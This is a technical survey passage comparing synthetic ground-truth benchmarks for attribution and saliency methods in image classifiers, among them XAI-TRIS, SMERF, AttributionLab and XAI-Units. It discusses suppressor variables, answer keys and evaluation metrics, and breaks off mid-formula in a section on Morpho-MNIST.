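In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the test to nonlinear tasks. Their templates are a T-shaped and an L-shaped tetromino, each made of four square blocks. Each data set has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, with 90% for training.

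| Task | How the classes differ | Pixels in the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| LIN | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right | Both locations |
| MULT | The same shapes, but they dampen the background instead of adding to it | Both locations |
| RIGID | A T or an L at a random position, turned by a multiple of 90° | The shape, wherever it is |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, with equal signs in one class and opposite signs in the other | Both shapes |

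In LIN and MULT, the key includes the place where a shape is missing, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. Keys that mark only the ink of a 3 mistakenly leave out the places where missing ink is informative.

Three of the tasks add the shape to the background, while MULT multiplies the two:

x = α · R(H(a)) + (1 − α) · G(η)

x = (1 − α · R(H(a))) · G(η)

Here a is the shape, H blurs its edges slightly, and R moves and rotates it in the RIGID task. The background is η, and α sets the signal strength. In the white version, η is independent noise and G leaves it unchanged. In the correlated version, G smooths the noise with a Gaussian filter 10 pixels wide, so two points 10 pixels apart have a correlation of 0.78. The third version replaces the noise with grey-scale photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers.

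Clark and colleagues tried 20 values of α and chose values at which the networks averaged at least 80% accuracy. The table gives the chosen α, followed by the accuracy of a four-layer fully connected network and a convolutional network.

| Task | White | Correlated | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | 0.03: 87.9%, 90.1% | 0.02: 100%, 99.9% | 0.1: 86.2%, 93.9% |
| MULT | 0.64: 85.8%, 100% | 0.04: 89.2%, 98.5% | 0.3: 91.2%, 91.3% |
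| RIGID | 0.575: 88.9%, 100% | 0.375: 99.5%, 100% | 0.6: 92.0%, 99.9% |
| XOR | 0.1: 99.9%, 100% | 0.1: 100%, 100% | 0.2: 99.9%, 100% |

The third architecture, logistic regression, can solve only the linear task. It reached 89.7%, 100% and 87.5% on the three backgrounds.

These accuracies show that the networks exploit correlated noise. With white noise, the best possible accuracy on LIN is about 92% at α = 0.03 and would be only 82% at α = 0.02. On the correlated background, all three architectures reached at least 99.9% at α = 0.02, which is possible only if they use some pixels to estimate the noise in others. It is less clear how much they rely on pixels outside the key, because the key includes the faint blurred rim of each shape, and a network could use the rim to estimate some of the noise.

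#### Metrics

Clark and colleagues used three metrics, all on absolute attributions. The first is precision at k, with k equal to the number of pixels in the key F. The earth mover's distance (EMD) treats the map and the key as two piles of sand of equal mass and finds the cheapest way to move one onto the other:

EMD score = 1 − OT(|a|, F) / δ

OT is the smallest total of mass times distance over all transport plans, and δ is the longest distance between any two pixels. Here a is the attribution map, not the shape. The third metric, importance mass accuracy (IMA), is the share of attribution inside the key. A map that marks only some of the right pixels can get a perfect IMA, which is appropriate if the network uses only those pixels. It scores lower on EMD and precision, although EMD penalises omissions less than precision does.

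The chance values of IMA and EMD differ widely. A flat map has an IMA of 12.5% for the fixed shapes and 1.6% for the smaller moving ones, before blurring widens the shapes. For a small shape in the middle of the image, a flat map has an EMD score of about 0.7, because no pixel is very far from the centre. An EMD score of 0.8 may therefore be only a little better than the score of a map with no information.

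Clark and colleagues therefore included four maps that do not depend on the network. Two are the outputs of Sobel and Laplace edge-detection filters, one contains random numbers, and one is the input image with its negative values made positive.

#### Results

The sixteen methods include those described at the start, several variants of SHAP and of the gradient, and PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Clark and colleagues ran nearly all of them with default settings, used zero as the baseline where a method needs one, and explained only images that every suitable network had classified correctly.

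No method was best across all tasks. Scores were usually lower on correlated backgrounds than on white ones, most clearly for IMA in the RIGID task. On correlated backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in RIGID and XOR, and it had the best score of all for the fully connected network in RIGID. The maps that ignore the network often matched the attribution methods on EMD and IMA, but most attribution methods beat them on precision in most settings. The claim that popular methods often fail to outperform random maps therefore depends partly on the metric.

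The filter's success follows from the design. In its usual form, the Laplace filter subtracts a pixel's four neighbours from four times the pixel, much as the two-pixel classifier subtracted the margin from the gap. It shrinks noise smoothed over 10 pixels to about a seventieth of its size but makes white noise about 4.5 times larger. On a correlated background, little remains except the outline of the shape. The filter shows where the shape is, which is what the key marks, but it contains no information about what the network did.

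PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and on XOR, but less well on RIGID, which has no fixed pattern for them to learn. LIME performed poorly on every task with the large images, but did better in an 8 × 8 version of the benchmark. Clark and colleagues suspect that image size is the cause, and a linear fit to 4,096 separate pixels does need far more samples than a fit to 64.

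The RIGID results call for some caution. Clark and colleagues point out that the shapes there are unusually conspicuous because the networks needed a strong signal to learn the task. At α = 0.575 on a white background, a shape is about ten times as bright as typical noise.

In the same task on correlated backgrounds, the maps for the convolutional network scored much better than those for the fully connected one, although the networks were almost equally accurate (100% and 99.5%). Clark and colleagues consider such differences a risk to users, who may expect equally accurate networks to have similar explanations. But a fully connected network has to learn each position separately, while a convolutional one applies the same filters everywhere, so the two may well rely on different pixels. If they do, faithful maps should differ.

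### Correcting the map with PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to remove suppressors from the map after an ordinary method has produced it. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model with weights w to the network's behaviour around one image, as LIME does. It then collects training images, gives more weight to those close to the image, and measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output ỹ = w · x:

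a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The constant λ keeps the result stable when few images are nearby. The result is an activation pattern for one neighbourhood rather than the whole data set. Gjølbye and colleagues use ỹ instead of the true label because using the label would explain the task rather than the network.

They illustrate it with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the class is the sign of s₁ · s₂. The best classifier uses (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁ · s₂. Its gradient with respect to the suppressor x₃ is s₁ − s₂, so LIME, SHAP and the gradient normally give x₃ some importance. According to their proof, PatternLocal gives x₃ exactly zero importance.

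That proof uses the covariances of the whole data set, although the method restricts itself to a neighbourhood, and the restriction changes the covariances. The two-pixel example shows the effect. If s also follows a normal distribution, with a variance of 1, and the neighbourhood is a Gaussian window of width h, the margin pixel's score relative to the gap pixel's is

a₂ / a₁ = −4 / (4 + h²)

For h = 10, the ratio is −0.04, so the suppressor almost disappears. For h = 1, it is −0.8, close to the −1 of the plain gradient. A window wide enough to remove the suppressor may be too wide to describe the network's behaviour near one image.

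Gjølbye and colleagues chose the window width and other settings separately for every data set and trained network. They ran up to 200 trials per method and kept the settings whose maps came closest to the ground truth on validation images. They tuned the competing methods in the same way, but PatternLocal had four adjustable settings, LIME had one, and the plain gradient had none. This tuning would not be possible on real images, which have no known ground truth.

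With these settings, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and RIGID tasks of XAI-TRIS, although the edge detectors did as well or better in RIGID with correlated noise. Another experiment gradually replaced white noise with correlated noise in the XOR task. PatternLocal's scores remained stable as the correlation grew, while those of all other methods fell. This is the best evidence that PatternLocal handles suppressors as intended.

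The results on brain scans were mixed. The task was to tell compact artificial lesions from irregular ones in 128 × 128 images, and PatternLocal and LIME scored superpixels instead of single pixels. The table gives the EMD as a distance and the share of attribution outside the lesions, so lower is better for both. The last two columns use only scores above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

| Method | Distance, full map | Outside, full map | Distance, top scores | Outside, top scores |
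|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

On the full maps, PatternLocal beat only LIME. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the many superpixels with moderate scores and consider it more realistic to look only at the top scores. On those, PatternLocal has the shortest distance, but integrated gradients still places much less of its attribution outside the lesions, although its results vary greatly from image to image. These results do not support the conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. The edge detectors, which did very well on tetrominoes, failed on the lesions because the lesions have soft borders.

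### Whitening the inputs

The other remedy is to remove the correlations before training, so that the network has no suppressors to use. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested this on the 8 × 8 version of XAI-TRIS. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes features uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Many transformations do this, and the study compares four of them:

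- Sphering rotates the data to their principal axes, rescales them, and rotates them back.
- Symmetric orthogonalization does the same with a matrix that equals the covariance matrix when the data have a mean of zero.
- Optimal signal preservation works from the correlation matrix.
- Cholesky whitening processes the pixels in order, leaves the first one unchanged apart from its scale, and removes from each later pixel whatever the earlier ones predict.

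The fifth transformation, partial regression, replaces each pixel with the part that the other pixels cannot predict. The results may still be correlated, so it is not strictly whitening.

Clark and colleagues trained new networks on each version of the data, required at least 80% accuracy, and applied sixteen attribution methods. Averaged over methods and tasks, the first three transformations brought precision and EMD scores almost back to their levels on white backgrounds. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped less. The gains varied considerably between attribution methods.

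In theory, the order should be different. The study also analyses a two-feature problem in which the noise no longer cancels completely. Suppose x₁ = s + n₁ and x₂ = n₂, where both noises have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best classifier reaches 84% with x₁ alone and 95% with both features. Its weight on the suppressor, as a fraction of its weight on x₁, depends on the transformation:

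| Transformation | Relative weight of the suppressor |
|---|---|
| None | −0.80 |
| Cholesky whitening | −0.69 |
| Sphering | −0.37 |
| Optimal signal preservation | −0.31 |
| Partial regression | 0 |

Partial regression is the only one of these methods that removes the suppressor, but it was among the weakest on the images. Clark and colleagues explain that the two-feature result does not extend to many features, because each pixel's residual then depends on all the other pixels. The result for Cholesky whitening depends on the order of the features. If x₂ comes first, the transformation subtracts its influence from x₁, and the best classifier again gives the suppressor a weight of zero.

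Partial regression replaces x₁ with x₁ − 0.8x₂, which is already the best combination of the two features. Despite the zero, the suppressor is therefore still subtracted, but before the classifier rather than inside it. A heatmap that marks only the first transformed feature looks clean because that feature now contains the suppressor. The second feature becomes x₂ − 0.4x₁, which varies with the class. Whitening can therefore change which features carry information about the class, but the benchmark still uses the original key.

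It also cannot explain an existing classifier, because it requires training a new one. The better scores may come from networks that rely less on the background rather than from more accurate attribution methods.

### Association with the class or use by the classifier

Wilming and colleagues say that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the class on its own. They accept that knowing which features influence a classifier can help with debugging. But they argue that people normally take a highlighted feature to be related to the outcome, so a method that highlights suppressors leads them to false conclusions. A doctor might stop trusting a good classifier because it seems to rely on something irrelevant.

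Anyone who judges attribution maps by how accurately they describe the classifier, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do, must reject this rule. The classifier f = x₁ − x₂ gives both pixels weights of equal size, so a map that assigns zero to the margin pixel describes it incorrectly.

For example, an 8 with n = −1 has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1. The output is +1 for this image and 0 for the zero baseline. Only the margin pixel differs between the two images, so it must account for the whole change. The activation pattern instead credits the gap pixel, which has not changed. In practice, someone who believes the margin is unimportant might crop it, which would reduce accuracy from 100% to 69%.

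The other side can answer that margin and gap do not change separately in the real data. If we remove the shadow from the earlier image, n goes from −3 to 0 and the pixels go from (−2, −3) to (1, 0), but the output stays at +1. No natural change in the lighting affects the decision, so someone who wants to know what distinguishes an 8 from a 3 learns nothing from the margin. Both answers are correct, but one concerns a change to a single pixel and the other a change to the lighting.

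The activation pattern can mislead if the network has not learned to correct for lighting and computes f = x₁ instead. The gradient is then (1, 0), which is right by either standard, but the activation pattern is (5, 4). It gives the margin pixel almost as much importance as the gap pixel, although the margin is unrelated to the class and the classifier does not use it. The pattern gives a suppressor zero only if the classifier cancels the shared noise exactly, so in a test on partly trained networks it could produce false positives that the plain gradient would avoid.

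The association rule has a problem with XOR. Each pixel of the T and the L is bright in half of the images of each class and dark in the other half, so on its own it has no association with the class. The 2022 rule would therefore make the correct map empty and count the pixels that determine the class as suppressors. Wilming and colleagues knew that such cancellation could occur but considered it rather irrelevant in practice. Clark and colleagues say in XAI-TRIS that their XOR key agrees with the earlier rule. That claim is wrong for single pixels, but they also accept features that are related to the class by construction.

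This wider rule gives sensible results in both cases. The label in XOR depends on the signs of the two shapes, so their pixels count. The lighting does not affect the label, so the margin still does not count. However, applying the wider rule requires knowing how the data arose, whereas anyone could check the original rule on real data with a statistical test.

The classifier's side also has no easy way to present its answer. For the 8 in deep shadow, gradient times input gives −2 to the gap pixel and +3 to the margin. Dark margins are as common among 3s as among 8s, but a reader would naturally take the +3 to mean that a dark margin is evidence for an 8. The margin matters only as a correction to the gap pixel, and a map with one number per pixel cannot show that.

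Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two standards by keeping only features that are associated with the class and that an ordinary method also marks. In the two-pixel example this leaves the gap pixel, even for the classifier that ignores the lighting, but in XOR it leaves no features.

A benchmark can avoid choosing between the standards by reporting scores on suppressors separately. It can also include pixels with independent noise, which are not associated with the class and cannot help correct for noise in other pixels. Any importance assigned to these pixels is wrong by the association rule, and it is also wrong as a description of the classifier unless the network has overfit to them.

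## Making sure the classifier uses the designed features

As the fifteen-pixel digits showed, a trained network may use only some of the pixels that predict the label, or may also use other pixels. A map that describes the network correctly then loses points when it is scored against an answer key based on the data.

### Two redundant pixels

In clean images of the 8 and the 3, the gap pixels x₁ and x₂ are either both lit or both dark. Take the linear classifier

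f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 4

The weights (8, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 8) all give +4 for every clean 8 and −4 for every clean 3, so no amount of clean data can tell them apart. Suppose training happens to produce (8, 0). A faithful map then marks only the upper gap pixel. Its precision against the two-pixel key is perfect, but its recall, the fraction of the key that the map finds, is only

recall = |marked pixels ∩ M| / |M| = 1/2

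A method that marked both pixels would get full marks and would be wrong about the network.

With bit-flip noise, the two gap pixels sometimes disagree. A network that uses both can then reach a lower loss than a network that uses only one, but not a higher accuracy. At ε = 0.1, the lowest possible cross-entropy loss is 0.33 with one pixel and 0.18 with both, so a tester can compare the measured loss with these values.

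*AttributionLab* demonstrates the same problem with a trained network. The data set has two images, one per class. One shows a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other shows a circle in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. Given only the edge objects, it still classified both correctly, but given only the central objects, it got one of the two right, which is chance. The paper concludes that the network ignored the centre completely. With two test images, the result shows only that the central objects were not enough to change the decision, but this already casts doubt on a key that marks both objects. In 2001 Leo Breiman, who helped create the seven-segment data, used the name "Rashomon effect" for the general phenomenon that many models can be equally accurate while using different information.

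*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses images of circular and square frames, and treats the designed answer as a fair benchmark only if the trained network closely approximates the designed function. It adds that some discrepancy between the two will always remain.

### SMERF and its buckets

One remedy is to choose training data in which no shortcut works, and then check that the network has learned the intended rule. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, do this with a framework called SMERF. Its images are 64 × 64 pixels and show up to three white objects at random positions on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 × 10 pixels, and a small box of 4 × 4. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which makes twelve combinations, called buckets. Kim and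 colleagues label the images by one of seven rules.

| Task | The label is 1 if | Lowest accuracy in any bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-FR | the large box is present | 100% |
| Simple-NR | the letter is B | 100% |
| Complex-FR | both boxes are present | 96.8% |
| Complex-CR1 | with the small box: the large box is present; without it: the letter is B | 95.0% |
| Complex-CR2 | with the large box: the small box is present; without it: the letter is B | 91.3% |
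| Complex-CR3 | with the small box: the letter is B; without it: the large box is present | 90.0% |
| Complex-CR4 | with the large box: the letter is B; without it: the small box is present | 92.3% |

The training set excludes any bucket that the rule doesn't label, such as a bucket with no letter when the letter determines the label. Each conditional task (CR1 to CR4) used 150,000 training images.

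To check which features the network uses, Kim and colleagues measured accuracy separately in each bucket, on 400 to 500 new images (last column). A network for the Complex-FR task that used only the large box would have zero accuracy in the buckets where the large box appears without the small one. An average over all images could hide this. For the 8 and the 3, the equivalent step is to include labeled images with only one gap pixel lit.

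The check has two limits. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold the output falls, so an irrelevant letter could still shift the network's score without changing its decision. The buckets also vary only whole objects, so they cannot show whether a network uses an entire box or just a corner of it.

Kim and colleagues tested ten attribution methods, some in several variants. They measured the shares of attribution that fell on the relevant and irrelevant objects. A method succeeded in a bucket if more than half of its attribution was on the relevant objects. The large box covers 2.4% of the image, so this threshold is far above chance.

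On the two simple tasks, most methods passed on average. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), and DeConvNet and guided backpropagation, which pass only positive signals back through the network. Only one variant of DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, succeeded in every bucket that mixed relevant and irrelevant objects in both tasks. Scores fell as more objects appeared in the image, even though the rule stayed the same.

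On the complex tasks, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached one half on average, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP for networks) dropped further. Only LRP on Complex-FR succeeded in every bucket of a complex task. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule a network followed. The decline also appeared with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16.

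Part of the decline may come from the answer key. The hardest bucket for most methods in Complex-CR2 contained the large box and a B. The label there is 0 because the large box is present without the small one, and the key tells methods to mark the box and avoid the letter. But without the box, the B would make the label 1. Treat the two objects as players in a Shapley calculation and let u be the network's probability of label 1 for a blank image. Then

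letter: ½ · (1 − u) + ½ · (0 − 0) = (1 − u)/2

large box: ½ · (0 − u) + ½ · (0 − 1) = −(1 + u)/2

If u is ½, the letter gets a quarter of the attribution, and if u is 0 it gets half. The value of u is unknown, because blank images have no label under this rule and the network was not trained on any. An exact method could therefore miss the pass mark, but it would not give the letter more than half. Many methods did, so those failures seem real.

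In a final experiment, photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background. Every method's worst-bucket score was then far below one half, even on the simple tasks. Kim and colleagues regard their results as a rough upper bound on how well methods perform in realistic settings.

### AttributionLab and its colour counter

Another remedy is to set the weights by hand instead of training them, as *AttributionLab* does. Its main network identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels. Each image has four patches in different colours on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). Inside a patch, each pixel has a 50% chance of showing the patch's colour and otherwise shows the background.

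The first building block tests whether a whole number x is greater than i:

G(x, i) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

For x = 6 and i = 4, this is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, and for x = 4 it is 0. Subtracting two such tests gives a detector for one particular number N:

D(x, N) = ReLU( G(x, N − 1) − G(x, N) )

With N = 5, the detector returns 0 for 4, 1 for 5 and 0 for 6. A pixel has the colour orange, (255, 127, 0), if all three of its channels match:

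C = ReLU( D(red, 255) + D(green, 127) + D(blue, 0) − 2 )

Three matches give 1, while two or fewer give 0. Convolutional layers add up the detections for each colour, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Every pixel of a given colour has the same effect on the total, so the answer key is +1 for each pixel of the winning colour, −1 for each pixel of the other three, and 0 for the background.

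Trained networks often behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data. The design imitates this with extra channels that respond to any colour that is neither a target nor the background, and random connections feed these channels into the totals. Pure black, (0, 0, 0), looks almost identical to the background but triggers these channels.

A method passes if its F₁ score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is at least 0.5. The results depended heavily on settings:

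- Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour.
- LIME failed with one algorithm for dividing the image into regions, just passed with another, and passed more clearly with a third, the segmentation model SAM.
- DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed only when the test ignored signs.
- Grad-CAM and two other methods that produce smooth, positive maps passed when the key contained only the positive pixels and was blurred to match.

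The DeepSHAP result is the clearest case of a fault in the method itself, since neighbouring pixels of the same colour have the same function in this network but received opposite signs. Integrated gradients fails for a different reason. Black pixels switch the extra channels on and background pixels leave them off, so moving from the black baseline to the image changes the output at every background pixel. Integrated gradients has to distribute the whole change, including the part due to the background. Its map correctly explains the difference between the image and a black square, but the key is based on a comparison with a dark grey square.

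The colour counter also allowed a test of the usual substitutes for ground truth, insertion and deletion. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image, starting with those a map ranks highest, and measures how quickly the output rises. Its ranking of eight methods had a correlation of 0.02 with the answer key's ranking, compared with 0.42 without the extra channels. For deletion, which removes pixels instead, the correlation went from 0.47 to 0.61. Eight methods are too few to trust the exact figures, but the direction makes sense because the inserted and deleted pixels had a black background unfamiliar to the network.

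### Unit tests for single behaviours

XAI-Units, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, breaks the problem into smaller pieces. Each test pairs a data generator with a handcrafted network that shows one behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function. Most of the tests use tables of about ten features, not images:

- a plain weighted sum
- conflicting features, where a switch cancels the effect of another feature
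- interactions, where a switch changes another feature's weight
- pertinent negatives, where a value of zero matters, like the dark gap pixels of a 3
- shattered gradients, where a tiny change in the input changes the gradient sharply
- features that add the same amount to every class score and so do not affect the prediction
- logical formulas such as AND and OR

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions for four of the behaviours, first for the handcrafted network and then for the trained one. The scales differ between columns.

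| Method | Conflict | Interaction | Pertinent negative | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175, 0.108 | 0, 0.124 | 11.9, 0.953 | 0.094, 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175, 0.060 | 0, 0.084 | 0, 0.345 | 0, 0.044 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175, 0.061 | 0, 0.089 | 0, 0.351 | 0, 0.045 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055, 0.068 | 0.073, 0.074 | 0, 0.218 | 0.010, 0.045 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470, 0.574 | 0.128, 0.131 | 0, 0.301 | 0.355, 0.187 |
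| LIME (linear) | 0.179, 0.253 | 0.099, 0.104 | 0, 0.247 | 0.064, 0.072 |

All methods did well on the plain weighted sum. Gradient times input failed badly on pertinent negatives, as expected from the empty heatmap of the clean 3. Integrated gradients had no error on them, presumably because the test uses a nonzero reference value for those features.

Even with handcrafted weights, the key depends on how a contribution is defined. In the interaction test, gradient times input and integrated gradients both match the key exactly, so the key apparently assigns all the credit to the weighted feature and none to the switch. Suppose a feature has the value 1, with a weight of 1 when the switch is off and 3 when it is on. With the switch on, the output is 3, and the key assigns 3 to the feature and 0 to the switch. Shapley values measured from zero assign 2 to the feature and 1 to the switch. Shapley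 sampling's error of 0.073 may therefore come from a different definition of a contribution rather than a mistake about the network.

The most useful finding was a fault in the DeepLIFT implementation in Captum, a popular attribution library. DeepLIFT should assign zero attribution to features that affect all class scores equally, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9 on this test. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the softmax outputs. The original method recommends applying it to the scores before the softmax, and moving the step there reduced the error to zero. The same software had an error of only 0.002 on the trained network, so a benchmark that used only trained networks would have missed the fault.

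XAI-Units also has image tests, which use trained networks and place shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often on every background, three methods placed about 95% of their attribution inside the object for a convolutional network, but only about 70% for a vision transformer, a network that compares image patches with one another. When certain objects tended to appear on certain backgrounds, the share for the convolutional network fell to about 50%. This fall is desirable because the network could now use the background. The transformer's 70% is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer draws on patches from anywhere in the image, in which case the maps may correctly show what it uses, and the object mask would be the wrong ground truth.

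### Networks made of logic gates

A group from Groningen, Twente and Delft builds image classifiers whose layers carry out logical operations. In the first version, by Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, each image is a 3 × 3 grid of small patterns. The first layer detects parts of patterns, and later layers combine the detections. With every output limited to the range from 0 to 1, a single unit can act as a gate:

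A AND B = ReLU(A + B − 1)

A OR B = min(1, A + B)

NOT A = 1 − A

For instance, one class requires a pattern at exactly one of two positions, i.e. (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). Another requires the pattern to be absent from the first four positions.

Brandt and colleagues derive the answer key by tracing influence backwards from the class score. AND and NOT pass their full influence to each input, and OR divides it among its active inputs. At the first layer, they multiply the influence by the detector's weights and then by the pixels' brightness. For a pattern that counts against the class, they multiply by one minus the brightness instead, so that dark pixels can receive credit for the pattern's absence.

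They scored fourteen methods from 0 to 1, taking signs into account. Integrated gradients got 0.94 and gradient times input 0.90. No other method exceeded 0.7, and LIME came last with 0.41. The top two methods had an advantage because, for patterns that are present, the key is itself a weight multiplied by a brightness. Deriving a key from the network removes the doubt about which pixels the network uses, but the designer still chooses the rules for dividing credit.

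The failures on particular classes depend less on such rules. When a class required a pattern to be absent, no method fully showed this. A detector for an absent pattern is off, and a ReLU that is off passes no gradient back to the pixels. Grad-CAM highlighted every copy of a pattern, including copies at positions that later layers ignored. This is because it averages the maps of the last convolutional layer, and the network selects by position only after that layer.

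*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented at a conference in August 2026, adds a hand-built vision transformer, a type of network that AttributionLab left for later work. It again reports that attribution methods highlight irrelevant copies of a pattern and miss features whose absence determines the class. It also reports that the methods explain nonlinear relationships incorrectly, and that their accuracy differs between pixels that contribute positively and pixels that contribute negatively.

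### Inferring use from 99% accuracy

Most benchmarks still train a network in the ordinary way and take high accuracy as sufficient evidence that it uses the designed features. Clark and colleagues required an average accuracy of at least 80% in XAI-TRIS. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, from May 2026, sets a higher standard. It places circles, squares and triangles on *Where's Waldo?* pages, gives all six classes the same distribution of backgrounds, and tests on pages that do not appear in training. Four networks reached about 99% test accuracy. The paper infers that they classify by the shape, and that the shape's pixels are a reasonable ground truth.

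The design rules out one shortcut, which is classifying from the background alone. A network that used only the background would be right one time in six, so 99% accuracy requires information from the shape. Two more conditions must hold for the shape's mask to be the correct attribution.

The network must use the whole shape for the benchmark to score maps fairly. A single corner may be enough to tell a triangle from a square, and a small patch of the interior shows whether the shape is filled, so a network could reach 99% accuracy from these pixels alone. The benchmark scores each map by its cosine similarity to the ground truth, which is √q for a map that evenly marks a fraction q of the correct pixels and nothing else. If the network used only a quarter of the shape, a perfectly faithful map would score 0.5.

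The network must also use nothing outside the shape, but it is doubtful that even an ideal classifier would meet this requirement. The shapes have random colours, so a network can find an edge only by comparing the pixels on either side of it. A filled triangle also leaves background visible where a filled square would cover it. The mask excludes these background pixels.

A tester could check both conditions without building a network by hand. If the network does not use the background, swapping the page behind a shape should leave the log-odds nearly unchanged. Covering one part of the shape at a time would show which parts matter. These tests resemble SMERF's buckets but compare log-odds instead of decisions. They cannot cover every possible image, unlike tests on the seven-segment display, which has only 128.

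### Do handcrafted networks resemble trained ones?

Nobody deploys networks with hand-set weights, so a method might fail on a peculiarity that training never produces, or pass because the handcrafted network is unusually tidy. Lee and colleagues concede that results on their networks may not carry over to real use, but argue that only handcrafted networks guarantee a match with the design, that the behaviours being tested occur in real applications, and that the trained versions let users see what changes when the guarantee is relaxed.

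*AttributionLab* relies more on logic. One counterexample refutes the claim that a method is faithful for all networks of a certain kind, but passing the test does not prove it. The counterexample must be a network of that kind, so the design uses standard layers, uneven weights and a realistic size. One of the networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, though the paper acknowledges that such a network does not fully resemble a trained one.

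The colour detector shows how large the difference can be. For an orange pixel, with the true background as the baseline, integrated gradients follows a path from (20, 20, 20) to (255, 127, 0). The detector's output stays at zero for the first 99.7% of this path and rises to 1 in the last 0.3%, so at most one of 50 evenly spaced sample points would fall where the output changes. At the exact colour, the function has a sharp peak and no well-defined gradient. Trained networks can be steep too, but there is little reason for one to learn a spike one brightness level wide at each colour.

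The comparisons in XAI-Units suggest that the objection matters for some behaviours. In the conflict test, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handcrafted network, worse than Shapley sampling, but 0.060 on the trained one, slightly better than Shapley sampling. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so that fewer gradients vanish. This can be only part of the explanation for integrated gradients, because its result depends on the function a network computes and not on how the units combine to compute it. The trained network must have computed a different function somewhere between the baseline and the data. In the interaction test, by contrast, the errors of Shapley sampling, KernelSHAP and LIME hardly changed.

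With the noisy 8 and 3, four softplus units compute the exact log-odds for the gap pixels, so a tester can build one network by setting the weights by hand. The tester can then train a second network of the same size on the images and run every method on both. If a method passes on the first network but fails on the second, the tester can change one pixel at a time and compare the two networks' log-odds to see whether the trained network computes a different function.

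## Between templates and handwriting: deformed figures and composite digit images

A designer can make template digits look more like handwriting by bending their strokes, or can start from real handwritten digits and control only their style or surroundings. Both approaches make the images more realistic, but the designer then knows only part of the ground truth.

### Figures made of bent lines

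Poels and Menkovski (2021), in *VAE-CE*, drew ten classes of figures from eight possible lines, much as the calculator display forms ten digits from seven bars. Each class is a fixed combination of lines, except for one class that has two versions. The generator imitates handwriting in four steps:

1. It cuts every line into 20 short pieces, places three to six forces at random points, and moves each piece in the average direction of the forces, with nearby forces counting more.
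2. It rotates the figure slightly, then centres and rescales it.
3. It varies the line width across the image, from 0.1% to 5% of the image's size.
4. It draws the result on 32 × 32 pixels with soft edges.

The designer still knows which lines a figure contains and where each piece ended up, so a mask can follow the lines as it followed the templates in MNIST-1D. The exact log-odds are no longer available, because computing them would require averaging over all the distortions that could have produced the same image. The best possible accuracy is therefore also unknown. The most accurate of five networks reached 97.3%, and its remaining errors could come from flaws in the network or from figures too distorted to identify.

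Poels and Menkovski tested explanations that are sequences of images instead of heatmaps. Their method, VAE-CE, turns a figure into one of another class, and each image in the sequence should change a single line. The figures' lines are known, so the correct changes are known too, and they can come in any order. The score is the squared pixel error against the closest correct sequence, so lower is better. VAE-CE scored 19.9, and the best competing method scored 25.4. Part of this lead came from VAE-CE's search for a good sequence, since the best competing model improved to 23.2 with the same search. Poels and Menkovski could not compute the score on MNIST because the true lines of a handwritten digit are unknown. They had to extract lines by thinning each digit and following each stroke until it turned too sharply, and the resulting explanations were noisier.

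The same generator would work well for testing heatmaps. A tester could redraw a figure with the same distortion and line widths but without one of its lines, then record the change in the network's log-odds to see how much the network relies on that line. The result would need careful interpretation, since a figure with a missing line may belong to none of the ten classes.

### Real digits with measured strokes

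Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Morpho-MNIST*, start from the handwritten digits themselves and measure their shape. They enlarge each digit fourfold, convert it to black and white, and compute the distance from every ink pixel to the edge of its stroke. The pixels midway between the edges form the digit's skeleton, and twice the average distance along the skeleton gives the stroke thickness. The slant is an angle,

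α = arctan(−S₁₂ / S₂₂)

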